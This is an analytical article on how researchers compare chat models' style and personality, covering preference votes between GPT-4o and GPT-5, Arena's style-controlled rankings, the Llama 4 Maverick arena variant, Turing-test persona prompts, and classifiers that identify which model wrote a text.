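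GPT-4o won 48% of the overall votes and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI describes this in one place as a slight preference for GPT-4o and in its conclusion as a "clear preference". The second description is too strong. The percentages correspond to about 408 votes against 366, and if evaluators had no preference, the difference between two such counts would have a standard error of about the square root of their sum:

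z = (408 − 366) / √(408 + 366) ≈ 1.5

This gives a p-value of about 0.13, so two equally popular models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. GPT-4o's share of the untied votes was 52.7%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The true margin is probably a little wider, because only 490 people held the 850 conversations, so some voted more than once. Surge AI would have needed about 2,700 untied votes to reliably detect a lead this small.

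The trait ratings are more informative. Evaluators flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, or roughly 77 conversations against 17. In the least favourable case, where no conversation had a flag for both models, z is about 6, which is still clearly significant after correcting for 13 ratings. The panel gave good evidence that the two models behaved differently but only weak evidence about which one people preferred.

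The evaluators' written explanations suggest why the vote was so close. Evaluators praised GPT-4o for natural phrasing and emoji, and some found it more emotionally intelligent. But it often ended without a follow-up question, which made some feel that it wanted to get rid of them. GPT-5 usually offered to do something next, which evaluators liked even though the offers were formulaic. Evaluators also disagreed about GPT-4o's emotional tone, and such differences in taste partly cancel out in an overall vote. One felt that GPT-4o was like a friend who had sensed her mood, while another, who had wanted practical advice, found its reassurance excessive.

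Evaluators also voted on which response had the better personality. This vote is more relevant to the users' complaint than the overall vote in the headline, which could also reflect the quality of the advice.

### The API and the product

Surge AI reached both models, `chatgpt-4o-latest` and `gpt-5-chat-latest`, through the API, which lets software send prompts directly to a model. These were sensible choices, but ChatGPT users were not always talking to one fixed model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that when GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT had an "autoswitcher" that sent prompts to different versions of GPT-5 depending on the task. ChatGPT may also add its own system prompt and details from earlier conversations. A fresh conversation through the API lacks those details, so it can't show whether a model still uses what it was told before.

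Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Scale AI, which ranks models by the preferences of chat users, was surprised by how differently `gpt-5-chat` and plain `gpt-5` performed, and noted that OpenAI had optimised plain `gpt-5` for API uses such as coding. The difference between versions could help explain why the Feedback Forensics judge rated GPT-5 as friendlier than GPT-4o when users were saying the opposite, though Feedback Forensics also used much more general prompts than Surge AI did.

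API tests can also go wrong. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025) recorded an average answer length of 8 for GPT-5, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, and a warmth score of exactly zero. The paper treats this as objective support for the users' complaints, but it is more likely that most of the calls returned almost nothing, perhaps because the model used up its output allowance on hidden reasoning.

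In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) concluded the opposite, that newer models had not lost empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language-model judge scored every reply. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice best left to professionals. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy.

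Their data are a poor test of the complaint. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. More importantly, every model's system prompt included the instruction to "be warm", which could easily hide a difference in default warmth.

### A persona instruction in the Turing test

In the Turing test, a person (the interrogator) chats by text with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this test to compare the same models with and without a persona instruction. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 five-minute games.

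The basic prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old character who likes video games. He mostly answers in fewer than five words, leaves out full stops and apostrophes, uses some slang and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

The table shows how often interrogators picked the model as the human.

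| Model and interrogators | Basic prompt | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, undergraduates | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5, online participants | 42% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, undergraduates | 26% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, online participants | 47% | 65% |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73% and Llama from 38% to 56%. The two models were about level with the basic prompt, but GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead with the persona. The persona helped GPT-4.5 by about 19 points more than it helped Llama, a difference of roughly 2.6 standard errors if one ignores that each interrogator played several games. An instruction can evidently bring out a difference between models as well as hide one. GPT-4.5 may have been better at playing the part.

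Jones and Bergen had first tried five prompts on seven models and kept the combinations that worked best, so this is not the effect of a typical persona instruction. The persona also changed length, punctuation, vocabulary and apparent knowledge at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of these fooled people.

Interrogators most often justified their choice by linguistic style (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. ELIZA won 23% of its games, about as often as GPT-4o with the basic prompt (21%). This suggests that people compared each partner with their idea of a chatbot's default character, and that the surly teenager persona did well partly because it was unlike that character.

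The later journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds a third study with conversations of up to 15 minutes, and the main result held. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

### Imitations of famous authors

Asking a model to write like Margaret Atwood is also a way to change its style by instruction, and readers can compare the result with her own writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and details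 of what to write about. They also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of these authors, making a separate model for each.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In some comparisons, both groups read an original passage by the author and chose the passage closer to the author's style. In others, they chose the better-written passage. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model.

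| Model and question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. For experts judging the style of fine-tuned models, the odds ratio is 8.16, which is the model's odds of winning divided by the human writer's. In a choice between two passages, the human's odds are the inverse of the model's, so the ratio is the square of the model's odds: (0.74 / 0.26)² ≈ 8.1. Experts therefore chose the model a little under three times as often as the human. The table's percentages for prompted models come from the odds ratios by the same reasoning.

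The results for prompted models depended heavily on who was reading. Experts usually rejected the imitations, while general readers saw no difference in how closely the imitations resembled the author and slightly preferred the imitations' writing. Experts also agreed with one another much more. On style, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.58, compared with 0.10 for general readers. The average from a large panel of general readers can therefore be precise even when the readers' tastes have very little in common.

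The experts seem to have noticed traces of the models' own style. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers were far less sensitive to machine-like writing. So prompting with 20 samples and a description left in the traits that experts disliked, and fine-tuning removed most of them.

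The two conditions are not perfectly matched, because the prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o imitating 30. The models also date from 2024, and a current model might imitate an author much better from a prompt alone.

Some of the experts talked about quality differently after they learned the source of the texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that many writers who discovered they had preferred AI text argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it, which a blinded reader can't see.

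### Telling people from machines

In several 2026 studies, people could not reliably tell human writing from AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants and found that they could not significantly distinguish human articles from those of six models, even small ones. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry. Fifty humanities students and graduates then labelled poems by established poets "human" 54% of the time and GPT-4's poems 52% of the time. With only 300 judgments, the real gap could be as large as 18 percentage points.

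Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed AI agents into three-member teams that worked together by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants said whether each teammate was human or AI. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones. That gives a score of 0.04 on the simple blinding index described earlier, where 0 means that guesses are unrelated to the truth. Software could identify the AI agents very accurately from clues in the conversations, but people relied on weak signs such as quick replies and fluent or scripted-sounding language.

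Although the same participants had almost no idea what kind of partner they were talking to, they easily noticed the agents' personas. Yan and colleagues had made some agents supportive and others contrarian. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the supportive agents 5.77 for supportiveness and the contrarian agents 4.47. For conflict, the ratings were 2.51 and 4.25.

Some panels do better than chance at identifying AI text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), people who often used language models identified AI text with 87.6% accuracy over about 9,000 examples. Seeing the texts side by side may also help. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants saw ten pairs of moral arguments, each with one human and one AI argument, and 80.1% of participants picked out the AI more than half the time. In *Can LLMs Address Mental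 Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and users of therapy recognised AI answers at well above chance, but those who could recognise them did not rate the answers significantly differently.

### Telling one model from another

None of these studies tested whether people can tell two models apart, which is a different task. Human writing varies so much that a terse model and a chatty one could both pass as human while sounding very different. A reader might also recognise AI text by habits that all chatbots share, which would not help her tell Claude from Gemini.

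There is little direct evidence on how well people can tell which model wrote an unlabelled answer. In Sun, Yin and colleagues' *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), software trained on 10,000 texts from each of five chatbots was 97% accurate at identifying which one had written a text, and it did at least as well on every pair of them. The researchers also tried the task themselves with just two models, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* puts their accuracy at 60% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. These judges were a few specialists who worked on this question daily. Ordinary readers might do worse, or might improve with practice and feedback.

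Asking people to name a model also tests whether they know its reputation. To test whether they notice a difference, it would be better to show them three answers to the same prompt, two from one model and one from another, and ask for the odd one out. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time, and nobody would need to know what Claude usually sounds like.

Evaluators who identify the models only somewhat more often than chance could still affect a close vote. Surge AI's evaluators saw GPT-4o's emoji after its warmth had been widely reported in the news, so some of them may well have guessed which model was which. If 65% guessed correctly and, as in the earlier example, believing that an answer came from a particular model shifted that answer's win rate by 10 points, the net bias would be 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3 points. That is slightly more than the 2.7 points by which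 GPT-4o's share of the untied votes exceeded half.

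## Public blind voting and the effect of length and formatting

Surge AI's 850 conversations were too few to settle a close vote between two models. LM Arena, the public voting site now called Arena, doesn't have this problem. It reports that its users had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. But the votes alone aren't enough to tell whether people chose an answer for its content or for its length and headings.

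### From votes to a ranking

Arena still uses the design that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced, in which users learn the models' names only after voting. Users can also compare two named models of their choice, but according to the site's *FAQ*, those votes don't count towards the ranking.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each language model gets a strength, β, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

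P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two models of equal strength each have a predicted win rate of 50%, and a model with a lead of 1 in strength has a predicted win rate of 73%. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means a predicted win rate of 64%.

A model's score reflects everything that voters respond to, so a 50-point gain looks the same whether it comes from fewer mistakes or added bullet points.

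### Adding style to the model

In August 2024, the research group that started the site tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* set out to explain why the small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested. LMSYS added four style terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>3</sub>z<sub>3</sub> + γ<sub>4</sub>z<sub>4</sub>)</sup>)

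Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. Each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly its feature is associated with winning. The software estimates these coefficients and the strengths jointly from the votes.

To calculate z, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, (A − B) / (A + B), and then rescaled the result so that the four coefficients could be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before rescaling, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The formula is cruder for rare features. The friendly sourdough answer has one word in bold and the plain one has none, which gives (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1, the largest possible value and the same result that fifty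 bold words would give.

The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If models X and Y are equally strong and X's answer is one rescaled unit ahead on bold alone, X's predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.019</sup>), or 50.5%. With a one-unit lead on length alone, it is 56%. If X is one unit ahead on all four features, the coefficients add up to 0.323 and the predicted win rate is 58%.

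LMSYS adjusted the ranking by running this calculation backwards, a method it called style control. Suppose X wins 55% of its battles with Y and is one unit ahead on all four features in every battle. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.20 in the exponent. Subtracting the 0.32 that the formula attributes to style leaves −0.12, which gives X an expected win rate of 47% when the answers match on all four features. X therefore ranks below Y after the adjustment, even though it wins more of their actual battles.

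### The 2024 results

The table shows how the overall ranks of five models changed. Models whose scores were too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

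The changes were similar on difficult prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary. The coefficients support this, but Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when length was controlled for and eight when formatting was. A model's adjustment depends on how long its responses are and how much formatting they use, as well as on the coefficients, so a small formatting coefficient can make a large difference to the ranking of a model that formats much less than other models.

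The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the formula. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, and the one for bold was 0.056 instead of 0.019. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so without a length term, the formatting coefficients included part of the effect of length.

This probably explains an apparent conflict with Feedback Forensics. Findeis and colleagues compared the traits of 10,000 pairs of arena answers, collected between June and August 2024, with people's votes. Structured formatting and verbosity had similar strengths, 0.17 and 0.16, but Feedback Forensics tests each trait separately, so the figure for formatting includes some of the preference for longer answers.

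Experts, like casual voters, tend to prefer long answers. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs, Findeis and colleagues measured a preference for verbosity of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Tone and emoji

Controls for length and formatting miss most of what makes the second sourdough answer sound friendly. In April 2025, Arena's *Introducing Sentiment Control* added controls for the number of emoji and the tone of the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chatbot's tone in each conversation as one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

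With the new terms, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost even to very negative answers in 54% of battles, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where a polite chatbot disappoints.

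These win rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, cheerful answers would have won more often even if no voter cared about tone. The coefficients are better evidence because the formula includes each model's strength. In Arena's analysis, positive tone still had a strong positive effect after that adjustment.

### Longer answers may also be better

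Including the models' strengths in the formula keeps the length coefficient from just reflecting that good models write more. β already accounts for X's general lead over Y, so the length coefficient depends mostly on how votes change when the gap in length between the same two models' answers grows or shrinks.

The formula that adjusts for length can still be wrong, because the length of a model's answers depends partly on their content. If X's answer to a tax question is longer than usual because it covers an exception that Y's answer omits, voters may choose X for the exception, but the formula would attribute part of that vote to length. Refusals could also make length look more important than it is, because they are usually short and usually lose.

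LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Its analysis is observational, meaning that nobody assigned the lengths at random, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The gap was even larger on a second voting site. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally interrupts a conversation to show the user two unlabelled answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with ties making up the rest. Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so the two answers probably differed in more than style.

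Scale AI also controlled for loading time and found that users preferred slower answers. It suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but admits that a factor missing from its formula could explain the result. This unexpected result is a good reason to be careful with the coefficient for length, which comes from the same regression.

Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. The API that Scale AI used for o3 did not consistently return formatted text, so some of o3's plain formatting may have come from how Scale AI ran it and may never have appeared in ChatGPT.

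### Judges and deliberate errors

An experiment can avoid the problem by changing the answers on purpose. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2025) had a model produce answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

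The judges may have missed the factual errors rather than preferred presentation over truth. A false date is harder to notice than a short answer, because finding it takes knowledge or a search. Wu and Aji also had judges rate accuracy and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about grammar, a separate question about accuracy should have helped, so the result fits better with their having missed the errors.

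Language-model judges have a similar weakness. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that these judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. The judges' preferences did not correlate with separate tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, judges switched to a rejected answer after it became more assertive or flattering, which supports this finding and comes closer to isolating the effect of style.

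None of these experiments gives a number that could replace the arena's coefficients. Wu and Aji deliberately used flawed answers, whereas arena voters mostly compare two competent ones. But the experiments make it plausible that presentation itself accounts for some of the effect of length and formatting on votes.

### When to adjust for style

The two sourdough answers give the same advice. If a researcher wants to know which model understands baking better, a vote for the friendlier answer is misleading, because the voter is responding to its jokes and encouragement. Style is then a confound, meaning that it affects the vote but isn't what she is trying to measure. The jokes and encouragement do matter if she wants to know which model people would rather talk to, and removing them would make the comparison less valid.

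Style control suits the first purpose better than raw votes do, but imperfectly. Some of the effect of style remains when voters respond to features outside the formula. The original version would have adjusted for the friendly answer's extra 14 words and its one word in bold, but not for "the little guy". Style control also removes too much when presentation is useful in itself. Numbered steps help someone who is cooking from a recipe, and a model that uses them when they help is arguably the better model.

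Arena's *Factuality in the Arena* (2026) makes a similar point, that it is reasonable to reward style, because a chatbot has to communicate well. But good presentation may hide errors, so Arena now checks for them directly. Its software extracts checkable claims from the answers, and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true and loses when they are false.

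Arena then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of battle, giving factuality a weight of 25%. Across about 130,000 battles between text answers, factuality and human preference had only a weak positive correlation. As the weight on factuality increased, the scores of GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, while those of Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. This method gives better evidence about accuracy than style control, which only estimates how much presentation might have misled people. But factuality is just one part of substance, since an accurate answer can still miss what the user needed.

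Different questions therefore need different evidence:

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Which model's answers do users prefer as written? | Votes without style control |
| Which would they prefer if length and formatting matched? | Votes with style control, as an estimate |
| Which model's answers are more accurate? | Fact-checking |
| Which styles do people like? | Votes between versions of one answer that differ only in style |
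| How do the models' styles differ? | The answers themselves, without adjustment |

A researcher studying default character mostly needs the last row, and public votes are a poor source for it. A model that wins 60% of its battles could be winning because it is warm, thorough or correct, and style control removes some of the differences she is looking for. The published answers are much more useful to her than the ranking.

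### Style on the leaderboard today

Arena still uses style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* gives no date for when style control became standard. But according to an August 2025 entry, the web search ranking would go back to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the chat ranking already controlled for style by default. Users have to switch on the factuality adjustment.

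Each coefficient is an average over many kinds of prompt, as the exception for search shows. Voters may want a long answer about the causes of a war and a short one about a train time, and a single coefficient for length would misstate their preference in both cases.

Arena now uses the same method to adjust for biases unrelated to formatting. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation, perhaps because they liked answers in a similar style, or perhaps because a model is better at continuing a conversation started by another model from the same company. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

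### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

If voters reward a particular style, a company can train a model to have it. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an arena score of 1417 but in the same sentence attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second.

Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) reported that users soon noticed the model on the arena behaved very differently from the one other services ran, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter, called the arena model's character "juvenile" and found the public model's tone reasonable.

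Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Findeis and colleagues had no access to that version, so they gave the same prompts to the public version and had a language-model judge compare its answers with the published ones. On their strength scale, the experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.94 for personal pronouns. It scored −0.37 for formal language and −0.14 for following the format the user asked for.

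A strength of 0.97 means that the judge found the arena version more verbose in at least 97% of the pairs. None of the differences in the earlier table between GPT-4o and the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models came close to this, so two models with the same name differed more in style than models from rival companies did.

The public version later entered the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported it in 32nd place on 12 April but noted that the gaps between models' scores were often marginal. Style control had moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The drop may have been small partly because the control covered length and formatting but not enthusiasm or emoji, and the experimental version did fall when Arena added those. The experimental version may also have given better answers than the public one, but the ranks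 alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

Readers also can't tell from the answers what caused the difference. Meta could have trained the two versions differently, giving them different weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It could also have used the same weights for both and given one a hidden system prompt with instructions to write long, excited answers full of emoji. Or some services may have run the public version incorrectly, which is how Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, explained the uneven quality that people were reporting.

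The companies' statements suggest that the experimental version was trained separately and so had different weights. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta told The Verge that it was a chat-optimised version, one of several that the company was trying out, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. None of these statements mentions the experimental version's system prompt, so a prompt could also have contributed to the effect.

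A researcher could test the prompt explanation by giving the public version a range of persona instructions and checking whether a judge could still tell its answers from the published ones. If the judge couldn't tell them apart under one of the instructions, a prompt would be enough to explain the difference, although Meta might still have used training. If the judge could tell them apart under every instruction, the researcher might not have tried the right one.

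Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now lists a model's score before public release only if the provider confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena relies on this confirmation and removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Providers may still test several variants anonymously and release whichever one voters like best.

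## Software that identifies a model from its text

Arena has to trust that the model it tested is the one the provider releases. Software could check this without anyone describing how the two versions differ. A researcher would give both versions the same prompts, label some of the answers by version, and use these to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups. The classifier would then label unmarked answers to new prompts. If the two versions wrote the same way, it would be right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

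If a classifier scores reliably above chance, the two versions' answers differ in some consistent way. Both versions need to answer the same prompts, or the classifier could learn to recognise topics instead. The test prompts need to be new, or it could score well by memorising what each version wrote about particular subjects. Even then, the score isn't enough to identify the cause of the difference, as with the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. A score at chance doesn't prove that the versions are identical, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

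Accuracy measures how often a difference lets a classifier identify the model, not how much the difference matters. If two models write identically except that one starts every answer with "Certainly", a classifier can reach 100%. If the only difference is that one model insults the user in a tenth of its answers, no classifier can do better than 55%, because the rest of its answers look like the other model's.

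### Accuracy on ordinary answers

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified five chatbots from 2024 with 97.1% accuracy. They trained another to identify four small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. It was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers then looked for the features of the text that explained these scores. In some tests they added an instruction to the prompt, and in others they altered the finished answers and trained a new classifier on them.

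| Version of the answers | Five chatbots | Four small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Prompt asks for one paragraph of at most 100 words | – | 93.0% |
| Prompt asks for plain text without formatting | – | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation or formatting | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
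| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Asking the small models for plain text lowered the classifier's accuracy by only five points, even though formatting alone was enough for 78% accuracy. The clues overlap, so the classifier can lose one and still identify the model from the others. This makes it hard to say how much any single habit contributes.

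A much simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, correctly identified which chatbot wrote 85.5% of the answers. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. The first token alone gave an accuracy of around 50%.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. The paraphrases are weak evidence for this because a paraphrase can keep the original's length, tone, layout and order of points. The summaries are better evidence because they discard most of an answer's style. An accuracy of 58% on them suggests that the models also differ in what they say.

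### Removing several clues at once

Because the clues overlap, a stronger test removes several together. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did this with one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the same 799 prompts, and the researchers measured the answers in four ways:

- Layout and punctuation: 25 counts, such as the numbers of headings, sentences and commas.
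- Grammar and vocabulary: measures such as the variety of words, together with common sequences of parts of speech.
- Wording: the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters.
- Embedding: a list of 1,536 numbers that another model uses to represent a text. It mainly captures meaning but also picks up some style.

The researchers altered the answers in stages. They first cut words from the beginning and end of each answer (15 from each end if it was longer than 50 words), which removed stock openings and closing offers of help. Next they stripped out headings, bold type, list markers and other formatting. Finally they put the text in lower case and deleted punctuation, symbols and emoji. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each complete answer without telling it which model had written the text. The most heavily altered version combined the paraphrase with all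 three stages of removal.

The table shows how often a simple classifier named the right model. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Version of the answers | Layout and punctuation | Grammar and vocabulary | Wording | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Beginning and end cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
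| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased only | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then all of these removed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

When the software used all four kinds of measurement, removing the surface clues lowered its score by 14 points and paraphrasing lowered it by 10. Doing both lowered it by 26, slightly more than the sum, so the two treatments seem to remove mostly different clues. The paraphrases barely affected layout and punctuation, because the researchers had told GPT-4o mini to keep the original's paragraphs and lists. A researcher who relied on paraphrasing to hide a model's style would leave much of its layout in place.

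The remaining 55.9% is more than four times the chance rate. Some of it may reflect tone and formality rather than content, since the paraphrasing instruction asked GPT-4o mini to preserve those too. A model that is always encouraging could still sound encouraging after the rewrite.

Paraphrasing can also change tone unintentionally. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) examined tools that rewrite text to protect the writer's privacy. The paraphrasing tool it tested made texts more impersonal and removed many signs of interaction and emotion. An ordinary paraphrase may change tone less, but a researcher who finds that two models seem equally warm after paraphrasing should check whether the paraphraser removed the warmth.

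### Subtracting the average answer

Most of what an answer contains comes from the question. Any model that answers the sourdough question will mention flour, water and feeding, and these shared words make the answers look alike to a classifier. Modarres and colleagues removed the shared part by averaging the eight models' embeddings for each prompt and subtracting that average from each one:

e′<sub>pm</sub> = e<sub>pm</sub> − (1/K) × Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sub>pk</sub>

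Here e<sub>pm</sub> is the embedding of model m's answer to prompt p, and K is the number of models. The result represents how that answer differs from the typical answer to the same prompt.

This raised the accuracy of the embeddings from 66.0% to 83.8% on the original answers and from 41.9% to 59.4% on the most heavily altered ones. In both cases, the adjusted embeddings were more accurate than all four kinds of measurement combined.

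A side-by-side comparison gives a judge a similar advantage. Someone who reads only the friendly sourdough answer may not know whether the cheerfulness comes from the model or is normal for baking questions. Reading another model's answer to the same question helps them tell which. But the subtraction requires answers from every candidate model, so it can't identify which model wrote a single text found elsewhere.

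### Why the studies' figures differ

Sun and colleagues' 97.1% and Modarres and colleagues' 81.4% are not directly comparable. Sun and colleagues' classifier had to choose among five models, which is easier than choosing among the eight in Modarres and colleagues' test. Sun and colleagues also adapted a large language model to the task using 10,000 training answers per model, while Modarres and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 640 answers per model.

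The accuracy figures are closer when the methods are more similar. Sun and colleagues reached 85.5% with five models using a simple word-frequency classifier, and Modarres and colleagues reached 80.1% with eight using measurements of wording. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the classifier and its training rather than from differences in how distinctive the models are.

The training texts matter even more when someone has rewritten the answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier on passages about financial risk by seven models. It identified 98.7% of the original passages and 96.7% of those translated into another language and back, but only 53.1% of paraphrases and 29.0% of passages rewritten to resemble company filings. Guessing would give 14%. A similar classifier whose training included such rewrites scored above 99%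 on all of them.

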